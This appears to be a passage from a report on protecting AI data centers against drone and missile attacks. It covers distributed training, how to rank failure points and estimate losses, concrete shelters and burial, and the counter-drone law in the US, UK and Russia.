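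*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google training method that makes links between distant sites much more practical, because it needs about a hundredth of the network capacity of conventional training. Separate groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model. Each learner sends small pieces of its copy to a central program, the syncer, which merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back, so no learner waits for the others.

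Google simulated failures in clusters of different sizes. The table compares conventional training, a version that can continue with fewer chips after a failure, and the new method with eight learners.

| Simulated chips | Conventional | Able to continue with fewer chips | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

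The percentages are the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work. At 150,000 chips, the size closest to the example, eight learners raise that share by only 10 percentage points over the version that continues with fewer chips. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, about three times as often as Meta's 18-minute figure implies, but also that the system reconfigures itself in tens of seconds, whereas Meta's full restart took 10 minutes.

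The models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones in Google's tests, but the largest had 9 billion weights, while Meta's full-scale test used a model with several trillion. Google ran the training on thousands of real chips and simulated the rest. The simulated failures hit chips at random, which is very different from losing a whole site for months.

Adding more sites may make the model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that, for the same amount of computing, the original version of Google's method gives lower quality as the number of groups grows or as they go longer between exchanges. Google says its newer way of merging copies helps when there are more groups, and that the method compares better with conventional training as models get bigger. Nobody has published a test of that claim on one of the largest models.

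The method could also help an owner rebuild after a strike. Google added borrowed chips partway through training a 2-billion-parameter model, and in another run mixed two generations of chips without losing quality. Small blocks of rented GPUs are easier to find than one large cluster, so an owner might be able to replace a lost site with several of them, including some with older chips.

If the 100,000 GPUs were divided equally among four distant sites, a 90-day outage at one site would lose 54 million GPU-hours, compared with 216 million if all the GPUs were at a single site that went down. The other three sites could continue the run at about three-quarters of its former speed, but only if each has its own power, cooling and training data, and the software can run without the missing site. The assessor should ask where the syncer, which merges the sites' work, runs and whether another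 site can take over. If none can, losing the syncer's site would leave the others training separate copies of the model with no way to merge them.

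## Ranking the single points of failure

An owner who has checked the power, cooling and racks will usually have found more weak points than the budget can fix. To decide where the money goes, the owner can ask four questions about each type of equipment:

1. How much of the site's computing stops without it?
2. How soon does the computing stop?
3. How long does it take to return?
4. Would the same event also destroy or disconnect the backup?

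The loss of computing can be much larger than the damage, as when failed network switches stop a training job on undamaged GPUs.

The time to return to service includes getting permission to enter the building, delivery, installation and testing. One event can have several return times. At North Hyde, one transformer was back in service in about a day, while another needed replacing. An assessor should record separate times for equipment that has lost its connection, equipment that technicians can repair and equipment that is beyond repair.

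### Why the fastest failures are rarely the longest

The table orders equipment roughly by how quickly its loss stops the computing. The replacement times for switchgear and transformers are based on published lead times and recent cases. The other restoration times are rough planning estimates, which an owner should replace with dated quotes.

| Equipment | How soon computing stops | Time to restore with spares or light damage | Time to replace without a spare |
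|---|---|---|---|
| GPU racks | At once, for the jobs running on them | Days to weeks | Months to years |
| Switches that connect the racks | At once for most training | Days | Months |
| Switchgear | At once for the load it feeds, unless a second path takes over | Days to weeks | About 10 months |
| Pumps in coolant distribution units | Seconds or less | Hours to days | Weeks to months |
| Pumps in the building's water loop | Tens of seconds | Hours to days | Weeks to months |
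| Chillers, cooling towers and outdoor fans | About a minute, or half an hour or more with a large tank | Days | Months |
| Main transformers | At once without backup; otherwise when the generators' fuel runs out | Weeks | One to four years |
| Generators | No effect while the grid works | Days | Months |

Of the systems that support the racks, cooling often fails fastest because the coolant near the chips can absorb only a few seconds of their heat. By contrast, a site with full backup can lose its main transformer and keep computing for a day or more on batteries and diesel.

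Replacement time depends on how manufacturers make and sell the equipment. They make many pumps in standard sizes, but they build large transformers to order and have often already promised GPU racks to other customers.

Fast failures need automatic protection, such as a UPS for the pumps, because no one can react within seconds. For parts that take a long time to replace, owners need to decide what to do before an attack, because a transformer ordered afterward goes to the end of the queue. An owner who ranks failures only by how quickly they happen may spend the whole budget on cooling and have no spare transformer.

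### Counting capacity-days

Capacity-days lost combine the size and length of an outage in one number:

capacity-days lost = megawatts of computing out of service × days they are out

A hypothetical site has 100 megawatts of computing in four equal halls. Each of its two main transformers can carry 60 megawatts of computing and the cooling that goes with it, so if one fails, the site loses 40 megawatts of computing. If the owner has no spare, the loss lasts 540 days and totals 21,600 megawatt-days. If the owner has a spare that technicians can install in 30 days, the total is 1,200 megawatt-days.

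The assumed 540 days is fairly optimistic, since the average wait for a large power transformer in 2025 was 128 weeks. With a wait that long, the loss would be about 35,800 megawatt-days. Generators could cover some of the missing 40 megawatts at first, but few owners could keep them supplied with diesel for that long.

The next table compares other losses at the same site. Apart from the switchgear's 44 weeks, the outage times are invented.

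| What the site loses | Computing stopped | Days out | Megawatt-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main transformer, no spare | 40 MW | 540 | 21,600 |
| The racks in one hall | 25 MW | 365 | 9,125 |
| The switchgear for one hall | 25 MW | 308 | 7,700 |
| The chillers for one hall | 25 MW | 180 | 4,500 |
| One main transformer, with a spare | 40 MW | 30 | 1,200 |
| All the coolant pumps, after an electrical fault | 100 MW | 1 | 100 |

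The pump fault stops the whole site within seconds, but if the racks shut down safely, the site loses less than a two-hundredth as much computing as it would from losing the transformer. Once the owner has bought the spare, the transformer ranks below the racks, switchgear and chillers, so it makes sense to redo the ranking after each large purchase.

These figures assume that the remaining halls can keep working. If the site runs one training job that can't continue without the missing hall, the loss is 100 megawatts until staff rearrange the job. When computing capacity returns in stages, the assessor adds up the losses from each stage. If the invented site lost both transformers and had one spare, it would lose 100 megawatts for 30 days and then 40 megawatts for another 510 days, or 23,400 megawatt-days in all.

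### Turning capacity-days into a budget

The owner needs a dollar value for a megawatt-day to compare a loss with the price of preventing it. The newest racks draw about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, so a megawatt supports roughly 310 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $10 per GPU-hour, a megawatt-day is worth about $75,000, and losing 40 megawatts would cost about $3 million a day.

Ordinary outages cost much less. In the World Economic Forum article *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour cites Uptime Institute survey data in which only about one in five significant outages cost more than $1 million.

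The spare transformer would save 20,400 megawatt-days, worth about $1.5 billion. At a cost of $5 million, it would pay for itself if the chance of needing it during its life were above roughly one in 300. This overstates the spare's value, because an owner facing a 540-day outage would move some racks elsewhere. But even if moving them recovered nine-tenths of the loss, the break-even chance would be about one in 30.

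This break-even figure is useful because nobody has reliable odds for an attack, and the owner only has to judge whether the chance is above or below it. The owner can also count ordinary fires and breakdowns, since a spare transformer helps after those too. But if a barrier works only against drones, the risk of drones alone has to justify its cost.

*How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Todd Stein, an investor, writes that companies choose large, concentrated sites because they are cheap to build and run, without counting the possible cost of shutdowns and repairs after an attack. He thinks several smaller, modular sites could be cheaper over their lifetime. That is reasonable for inference, but he offers no calculation, and splitting up a training cluster has its own costs.

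### How a shared cause defeats the backup

The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate how much a common-cause failure weakens a backup. It divides each unit's failures into those that happen independently and those with a cause that disables every unit in the group. Beta (β) is the share with a common cause. If Q is the chance that any one unit fails, then for two units:

chance that both fail = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

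If two units each have a 0.01 chance of failing in a given period and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If a tenth of each unit's failures instead have a shared cause that disables both, the chance is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. This is roughly eleven times higher, even though each unit is as reliable as before.

Under the same formula, another spare may add little protection. If failures were independent, a third unit would make a total loss a hundred times less likely. With a beta of 0.1, it reduces the chance only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared cause disables all three units. Separating the original two units well enough to cut beta to 0.01 would reduce the chance to about 0.0002 without buying more machines.

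The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more detailed method for reactors, which gives a separate probability for each number of units failing together. That method needs records of past failures, which barely exist for attacks on data centers. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) says the beta-factor model can be useful when such information is limited. The model's main weakness is that it treats every common cause as disabling the whole group. That is sensible for a pair of transformers but too pessimistic for 11 chillers, since a fire might destroy only two of them.

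The NRC lists several things that can link failures, including design, maintenance and environment. Placing equipment farther apart helps with some of these more than others. Two chillers in separate yards are unlikely to burn in the same fire, but one voltage dip on the grid can stop both if their controls have the same settings.

In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at US nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that only about 10 percent involved similar equipment at different reactors. This suggests that separating equipment usually makes shared failures less likely. However, these were ordinary faults, and an attacker can deliberately strike two places.

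A beta taken from ordinary breakdowns is therefore too low for an attack. The assessor should ask how likely the backup is to fail once a strike has destroyed the first unit. If the two units are side by side, the assessor should assume both are lost unless a fire or structural engineer can show otherwise. Placing the units apart isn't enough if they share a circuit, as two of the transformers at North Hyde did.

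The invented site shows how much position can matter. Suppose the owner has to choose between two layouts, neither with a spare:

| Layout | Chance that losing one transformer means losing both | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two 60 MW transformers, far apart | 10% | 24,840 megawatt-days |
| Two 100 MW transformers, side by side | 50% | 27,000 megawatt-days |

Either layout loses 54,000 megawatt-days if both transformers fail. The larger pair is a full 2N design, so losing one transformer would not interrupt any load. Its average loss is still higher because its two transformers are much more likely to fail together. The percentages are assumptions, and the larger pair would have the lower average loss if its chance of failing together were below 46 percent. An owner who can afford it should install the larger transformers and place them far apart.

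### Can one cheap drone disable a billion-dollar site?

The Week's *Data centers* warns that a "remote-controlled drone that costs less than a new car" can cripple digital infrastructure worth billions. An article quoted on RUSI's website says one drone can knock out a facility, for instance by hitting its power supply or cooling. In the same article, RUSI's Joseph Jarnecki calls the cost of an attack minimal compared with the potential damage.

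The price of the site is realistic. Jabbour cites an average US construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt, which puts a 100-megawatt data center at about $1.2 billion. An AI site of that size would cost $5 billion to $6 billion including its computers, based on the NVIDIA chief executive's figure for a one-gigawatt site.

Whether one drone could disable a data center depends on how long the shutdown has to last. Very little damage can stop a site for a few hours. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage to the AWS sites in the Gulf as moderate but the disruption as extensive. A shutdown lasting months usually requires a fire that spreads or the loss of something the owner can't quickly repair or replace.

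The site's design also matters, as the table shows.

| Part of the design | The claim is plausible if | The claim is false or much weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Power | All the GPUs depend on one supply with no backup | Each hall has separate supplies and tested backup |
| Cooling | One plant or set of pumps serves every hall | Each hall has its own cooling, away from the others |
| Fire response | Firefighters have to shut off the whole site | They can isolate one area |
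| Computing | One training job needs every hall | The halls can work independently |
| Spares | None, or all beside the equipment they replace | Compatible spares are stored elsewhere |

Some new AI sites have features from the plausible column, such as the Microsoft site that relies on a dependable local grid and has no backup power for its GPUs. That may be a good tradeoff in peacetime, but an attack that cut grid power would stop the GPUs immediately. They could restart soon after power returned if nothing else was damaged.

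The best counterexample from 2026 is the Yandex site in Kaluga, which lost only some of its modules. The campus covers about 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, so its size may have helped as much as its modular design.

Sergey Vinogradov argues in CNews that separately engineered modules limit damage and let staff repair one while the others run. He works for Datark, a Russian company that sells modular data centers, but his reasoning is sound if the modules don't share power, cooling or controls. Walls between modules help only if they survive the blast, and he points out that an explosion can break fire barriers and disable the fire suppression system just before a fire starts.

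Other strikes in October had different results. Yandex's Sasovo and Vladimir sites stopped completely. Vinogradov reports that VK, a Russian social media company, said its services were working normally after an October 18 attack on one of its data centers, though it didn't disclose the damage. These cases show that an attack may stop all, part or none of a site's services. It remains unclear whether a single drone is enough to disrupt service, because public reports seldom establish how many reached the building. As late as August, Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) noted that very few drone incidents at data centers had been publicly reported.

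An attack can also cost more than the price of one drone. Stein says drones often cost less than $50,000, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that air defenses destroyed 26 drones over Kaluga and nearby districts on the night of the strike. At $50,000 each, those would have cost $1.3 million, though some may have had other targets.

Jarnecki's point about cost holds even where the one-drone claim is wrong. If a strike destroyed the chillers for one of the invented site's four halls, three-quarters of the computing would continue, but the owner would lose 4,500 megawatt-days, worth about $340 million at the assumed rent. If all four halls depended on the same chillers, the loss would be four times as large.

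A service can also keep running after the site that hosts it is disabled. According to a Scientific American article summarized by Interfax-Ukraine, the strike that destroyed MiroHost's Kyiv data center affected only about one in 20 of its customers, because the company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

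## Protecting the site with barriers, distance and air defense

After deciding which equipment to protect first, an owner has to choose how to protect it. The cheapest measures keep a single fire or explosion from disabling both the main equipment and its backup. Stronger measures help equipment survive a hit, and the most expensive ones involve moving the site or trying to bring the drone down. The table lists physical changes roughly in order of cost. Detection and active defense come last because they need trained people on duty at all hours and often government permission.

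| Measure | What it helps against | Main cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating backup units | One fire or strike disabling both | Land, longer cables and pipes | Hard to add to a finished site |
| Fire walls | Fire spreading to the next unit | Small compared with the equipment | Less airflow and less room for cranes |
| Smoke control | Soot reaching the servers | Detectors, dampers and filters | Closing the air intakes can stop the cooling |
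| Screens and nets | Small drones, fragments and observation from the air | Usually a small share of the site's cost | Less airflow, slower maintenance |
| Concrete shelters | Drone strikes and fragments | Roughly $3 million to $12 million per large transformer in Ukraine | Long construction, with equipment switched off |
| Burial | Strikes from above | Tens of millions of dollars per substation in Ukraine | The heat still has to get out |
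| Dispersal | Losing everything in one attack | Extra land, grid connections, networks and staff | Harder to train one large model |
| Detection | Being caught unprepared | Sensors and round-the-clock staff | False alarms and legal limits |
| Active defense | Drones and, with military systems, missiles | Very high; governments usually pay | Falling debris, radio interference |

### Distance, fire walls and smoke control

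Distance is the simplest way to keep one fire from destroying two machines. At North Hyde, the standby transformer more than 30 meters from the fire was undamaged. On a new site, spacing requires more land, longer cables, which waste some power, and longer pipes, which need stronger pumps. On a finished site, moving a generator is expensive and takes it out of service for a while, so it may be better to leave it in place and put the next one somewhere else.

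A fire wall can partly replace distance where space is short. NFPA 850, an American guide to fire protection at power plants, recommends separating large outdoor oil-filled transformers with a wall that resists fire for two hours. Without a wall, it recommends about 15 meters of space if a transformer holds more than about 19,000 liters of oil. The guide deals with accidental fires, so an owner planning for an attack should treat these figures as a minimum and ask a structural engineer whether the wall would survive an explosion. The wall must also leave room for a crane and for enough air to reach the transformer's radiators.

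Owners can limit fires by choosing transformers filled with ester fluids, which keep burning only above 300°C, compared with roughly 170°C for mineral oil.

Smoke detectors in the air intakes can protect the racks by closing dampers (movable metal plates) before much soot gets in. A liquid-cooled hall can often keep running with its dampers closed, because most of its heat leaves through the coolant. A hall cooled directly by outside air has to shut down its servers when the dampers close, unless it has another way to cool them. If the building has intakes on more than one side, staff can close those on the smoky side and run fewer servers on air from the others. Finer filters catch more soot but slow the air, so the fans use more power.

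### Screens and nets

Operators can build screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, Peter Judge of Uptime Institute told Scientific American (Stokel-Walker, 2026). They can also hang nets or screens to make a site harder to see from the air, according to the same article.

*Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some Russian operators were shielding their outdoor equipment by early September, before the October strikes. Authorities were also putting up frames for nets at a large Moscow substation. More operators installed nets after the strikes, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*.

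No operator is known to have published results from using nets to protect a data center. In a leaked document, the Russian oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many defenses of this kind cannot guarantee a facility's safety from explosions or debris. Nets are best seen as a way to reduce damage from small drones.

Screens can also weaken the cooling they protect. If a screen cuts the airflow through a chiller's coils by a tenth, air that previously warmed by 10°C has to warm by about 11°C to remove the same heat. If it cuts the flow by a third, the air has to warm by 15°C. The chiller then works harder and has less spare capacity on a hot day. A screen that traps exhaust air makes this worse, because the chiller draws the hot air back in. After installing a screen, the owner should test the cooling at full load in hot weather and make sure the panels come off quickly enough for repairs.

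### Ukraine's concrete shelters for transformers

The best evidence on how barriers perform comes from Ukraine's power grid. Russia began massive strikes on the grid in October 2022, and the Ukrainian government later defined three levels of protection for the most important substations. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor, describes these levels.

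| Level | What builders install | What it is meant to withstand | Progress by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and wire baskets of rock | Fragments | Ukrenergo, the grid operator, installed it first at key equipment |
| II | Concrete structures around transformers | Attack drones | 69 transformers moved in and connected |
| III | Much larger permanent structures | A direct hit by a single missile | None finished; work suspended |

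The Level II shelters have worked well. Energy analyst Oleksandr Kharchenko counted one transformer destroyed among 74 protected facilities by mid-October 2025, after a direct missile hit. Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025) bases its headline figure on that count. The figure is the share of sheltered facilities that survived, not the share of attacks stopped, and some of those facilities may never have been hit. More usefully, Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads the state agency that built some of the shelters, says they withstood strikes at more than 14 substations.

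Officials have since made stronger claims. Sukhomlyn said in January 2026 that his agency's sites had lost no transformers, even on days with up to 12 direct drone hits, according to NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026) reported that the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said some shelters had survived as many as 20 hits. But a parliamentary commission had already recorded the loss of a transformer in one of the agency's shelters, so Sukhomlyn may have been counting only drone attacks. Both officials have reason to praise the program, but the commission, which criticized its prices, also found only one case of a missile penetrating a Level II shelter.

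Shelter prices varied widely. Ukrenergo paid an average of up to about 120 million hryvnias (roughly $3 million) to shelter each transformer. The news outlet Nashi Hroshi put the state agency's cost at 200 million to 500 million hryvnias (about $5 million to $12 million). The commission found that the agency's prices were three to four times higher than market levels. Shmyhal said a shelter costs less than one Patriot missile, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*. The newest Patriot missiles cost about $4 million, so his claim is plausible at Ukrenergo's price but not at the agency's.

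Level III was far more expensive. The agency signed 22 contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias, or more than $100 million each. Foreign donors saw no point in financing an untested design at every site.

The shelters were also slow to build, and Sukhomlyn said the agency's work at 22 substations took two years. Builders had to switch equipment off while they worked, so Ukrenergo divided its program into phases to limit power cuts, according to hromadske's *Over half of Ukrenergo's facilities shielded from drone attacks*. An owner who waits for a war to start may have to choose between leaving a transformer exposed and shutting it down to build a shelter.

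Protecting transformers did not prevent all power cuts. Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at Ukrenergo's facilities between January 1 and February 24, 2026, according to OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026), and some power cuts that winter lasted more than 24 hours. Russia also hit power plants, which are too large to enclose. Sukhomlyn estimated that covering one big thermal plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor. Ukrenergo has started adding shelters for substations' control equipment, since a transformer is useless without it.

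In November 2025, Volodymyr Kudrytsky, the former head of Ukraine's grid operator Ukrenergo, said that more than 70 of the company's 160 to 180 large transformers had shelters. He thought these were enough to supply all or nearly all of the country's demand, because the full set could carry two or three times as much power as people used (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity*, 2025). A data center with spare transformers could likewise shelter only as many as it needs to carry its essential load.

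A $3 million transformer shelter looks reasonably priced for an AI site. At the hypothetical 100-megawatt site, losing one main transformer with no spare would cost about $1.6 billion in computing, so the shelter pays for itself if its chance of preventing that loss is above roughly one in 540. With a spare on hand, the loss falls to $90 million and the break-even chance rises to one in 30. The spare should usually come first, because it also helps after an ordinary fire.

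Chillers are harder to shelter than transformers because they need much more air. Sukhomlyn's approach to power plants, which is to protect the parts that would let a plant keep running at reduced output, suits chillers better.

### Going underground

By February 2026, Ukrenergo had put one substation in an underground concrete bunker and was working on a second, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. Each underground substation costs tens of millions of dollars, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*. Burial therefore costs several times as much as a concrete shelter, but it can cover more of the substation.

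Data centers already operate in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. A large AI site is harder to bury because so much heat has to reach the surface. A buried 100-megawatt hall still needs about 100 megawatts of cooling above ground, along with power and fiber connections. If a strike destroys the outdoor fans, the racks survive but have to shut down.

Russian specialists raised the same problem in Kommersant on October 13 and warned that relocation takes time and large investments. Anton Averyanov of the technology group ST IT said moving underground would not remove the risk entirely. Burial makes more sense for valuable equipment that gives off relatively little heat, such as switchgear, network switches and checkpoint storage.

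### The UAE's change of plan

The UAE is reviewing its plan to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single site in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the project said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026).

Sources also told Reuters that officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The sources expected the redesign to include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. The first phase, the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, would stay on the original site with some added protection.

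None of these changes has been announced. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and couldn't establish how close the government was to a decision or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

Dispersal limits how much one attack can destroy, but it complicates AI training and requires separate land, substations, cooling and guards for each site. Five 1-gigawatt sites would each be about as large as today's biggest AI data centers, so the UAE would still have to protect each one. Dispersal helps little if the sites share a power line or fiber route, or if an attacker can reach them all.

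According to Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026), the UAE may also put parts of Dubai's new main airport underground.

### Detecting drones and trying to stop them

A detection system can combine radar, cameras and radio sensors. Even a minute's warning gives staff time to take shelter, save a checkpoint, start the generators and close the smoke dampers, though detection doesn't stop the drone itself.

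A data center needs a response to air-raid alerts that it can repeat often without losing much computing time. Alerts in Ukraine's Chernihiv region lasted an average of 13.5 hours a day in early 2026, according to NV. A data center there that stopped work for every alert would lose 56 percent of its computing time, even if it were never hit. The operator should shut down fully only when a threat is confirmed and immediate.

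Active defense means jamming a drone's radio signals, taking control of it or destroying it with guns, interceptor drones or missiles. Ukrenergo spent 409 million hryvnias (about $10 million) on electronic warfare equipment in 2024, but had fully equipped only 10 of its 22 priority sites by the end of the year.

Debris from a destroyed drone can still fall on the site, and debris may have caused the damage to AWS in Bahrain. Jamming drones can also disrupt phones, emergency radios and the satellite signals that many data centers use to synchronize their clocks.

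Air defense is also scarce. Averyanov questioned in Kommersant how many of Russia's roughly 250 data centers the military could protect. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that AI data centers in the United States need at least $2 billion in additional cyber and physical defenses by 2030. That estimate cannot include much missile defense, since one Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1 billion.

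### Russia's three categories

In October 2026, after strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK sites, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers. They apply to planned, unfinished and operating sites, whoever owns them. The ministry's task force sorts critical data centers by what would happen if an attack damaged them. The Russian technology site iXBT lists the type of building the task force recommends for each category.

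| Category | Likely effect of damage | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1, strategic | Disrupts key government functions for at least an hour | Underground or in a bunker |
| K2, regional or industry-wide | Disrupts economically or socially important systems for at least four hours | Permanent building above ground |
| K3, corporate | Serious losses for individual organizations | Ordinary building above ground |

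The task force also wants planners to consider a site's distance from borders, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs. It says buildings should protect server halls, power and cooling from blast and fragments, and operating sites should become less visible from the air. Its other recommendations cover electronic warfare, backups of critical services and a center to coordinate operators with the military and emergency services.

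Ranking sites by their effect on the state makes sense for public services, but it may undervalue AI training. A company's largest GPU cluster could fall into K3 even if a long outage would cost billions of dollars.

News reports give two different estimates of 5 to 10 percent, one of which is for the added cost of a site. TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026) quotes Roman Chustuzian of the investment company KAMA FLOW, who told Kommersant that even if protective structures, nets, sensors and backup connections added 5 to 10 percent, this would be far better than losing 87 percent of a site's value and months of work. He seems to be conceding the figure for the sake of argument rather than giving a costed estimate, and he doesn't mention burial.

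Experts cited by CNews expect the work to take six months to a year and to permanently raise the prices data centers charge customers by 5 to 10 percent on top of inflation. Kommersant, also citing people in the industry, puts the increase at about 10 percent. Neither estimate comes from the ministry.

The document only makes recommendations, but operators have a strong reason to follow them. Antoniuk reports that a decree President Vladimir Putin signed in August lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose owners protect it poorly.

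### Who may stop a drone in the United States

A private data center owner in the United States generally may not jam, seize or shoot down a drone. The Communications Act bans deliberate interference with licensed radio signals. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime.

Owners may legally watch for drones with cameras, infrared and acoustic sensors, and radar. The law is less clear on sensors that pick up a drone's radio signals. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warn in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* that a new federal rule leaves doubt about whether wiretapping laws cover these sensors. They want the government to exempt sensors that collect only data such as location and speed. An owner should get legal advice before buying a radio sensor.

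Until recently, only a few federal agencies could disable a drone. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025, extended that power to trained state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. They may use it against credible threats to people, major events and critical infrastructure. The rule implementing the law took effect on July 1, 2026.

Under the rule, officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their operators, but those who will disable drones must train in person at an FBI center in Alabama, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Their agency must normally notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation and submit a plan at least seven days before. It must also coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tell air traffic control within about five minutes of activating a system, and report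 any action within 48 hours.

These deadlines are better suited to a planned event, such as a football match, than to a sudden threat to a data center. Also, by July 2026 only 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies had staff trained to disable drones, Crenshaw and Roberti note. A data center owner should ask whether the local police are among them, rather than assume that a call will bring someone who can stop a drone.

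The legal basis for police jamming is also in dispute. In July, the Federal Communications Commission issued orders that temporarily let police use approved jammers. The wireless industry group CTIA asked the commission to reconsider, arguing that Congress never exempted police from the ban on interference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The nationwide radio permission lasts 180 days and expires in late December unless the commission renews it. Police counter-drone powers expire at the end of 2031, according to C-UAS Hub's *NDAA Expands C-UAS Authorities for State and Local Law Enforcement*.

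Congress may eventually give owners more power to stop drones. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April would let trained owners of designated high-risk sites do so themselves. The bill names nuclear plants and key substations, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026), but data centers would need a separate designation. The SAFER SKIES Act also requires a report on extending counter-drone powers to infrastructure owners, according to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*.

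The US military can defend its own bases and certain other sites, but commercial data centers have no general right to military protection. The Pentagon's request for $20.6 billion in counter-drone spending in fiscal 2027 is for military bases and other defense assets (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026, *Drones and National Security*). Protection is even less certain for American-linked AI data centers abroad. American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes them.

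### No-fly zones over data centers

The FAA proposed in May 2026 to let owners of important sites apply directly for limits on drone flights overhead. Private owners currently need a government sponsor. A data center could qualify if its loss would seriously harm national security or several other industries, or if it handles at least 1 terabit of internet traffic per second at peak. The criteria don't include the number of GPUs or power capacity, so a very large training site would have to show that others depend on it.

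The restriction would stay within the owner's property lines and usually reach up to 400 feet. The FAA (2026) calls it a "virtual no trespassing sign" and would give owners no new power to stop a drone. It would mainly keep law-abiding pilots away, so any drone that still entered would be more suspicious. A final rule was still six to twelve months away at best when comments closed on August 5, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure Operators for Section 2209*.

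### Who may stop a drone in the United Kingdom

British owners face similar limits. Jamming a drone without authorization is an offense under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. A 2021 law lets police order a drone's operator to land it, and lets senior officers authorize the use of equipment that interferes with the drone.

Since January 1, 2026, most new types of drone sold in Britain have had to broadcast their identity and position, which makes it easier to tell ordinary flights from suspicious ones. That month the government also introduced an Armed Forces Bill with powers for authorized military personnel to stop drones that threaten defense sites. These powers don't extend to commercial data centers, whose owners would still have to call the police. An operator should check which of the bill's provisions are in force.

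### Whether data centers count as critical infrastructure

The United Kingdom made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave them a dedicated government team for serious incidents and better access to the security agencies, but no power to stop drones. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require larger data centers to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents.

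Data centers are not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the United States recognizes, but many qualify as part of the information technology or communications sector. Police may therefore be able to protect them under the SAFER SKIES Act. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the 16 sectors, offers free security services to private owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

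Making data centers a separate critical infrastructure sector would mainly settle who is in charge of protecting them. The American Security Project argues that no federal agency is now responsible for studying the risks to data centers and leading the response to an attack. It wants a 17th sector under CISA with basic security standards, and notes that federal rules don't require background checks on staff with access to AI data centers.

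Three of the four witnesses at a congressional hearing in April 2026 favored some form of separate status for data centers, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. The fourth, Scott Algeier of an information-sharing group for technology companies, took no position but said data centers were already part of the discussions. A new sector could speed up warnings and repairs by giving owners one agency to call, but it would not provide air defense.

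### Is hardening worthwhile if a state can still destroy the site?

Oleksandr Olshansky runs MiroHost, whose Kyiv data center was destroyed in September. He doubts that physically protecting a data center in a war zone is viable. He told Scientific American that no fire suppression system can cope with a direct hit and that real protection would mean building deep underground, which he considers unrealistic.

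Good evidence supports his view. Datagroup's Kyiv site survived a drone strike and was then destroyed by ballistic missiles. Ukraine gave up, at least for now, on the shelters meant to withstand missiles. An executive at DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, said air defense may be the only effective way to protect thermal power plants from missiles. A state can also keep attacking until something fails. On this view, an owner should put the money into a second site.

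Barriers and spacing can be worth their price even if they only limit the damage. If a strike destroys the chillers for all four halls of the hypothetical site, the owner loses 18,000 megawatt-days. Spacing that limits the damage to one hall's chillers cuts the loss to 4,500 megawatt-days, and stored parts that halve the repair time to 90 days cut it to 2,250. At an assumed $75,000 per megawatt-day, the two measures together save the owner about $1.2 billion.

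DTEK likewise concentrates on restoring its power plants quickly because it can't enclose them. It spent almost 10 billion hryvnias on repairs between 2022 and 2024.

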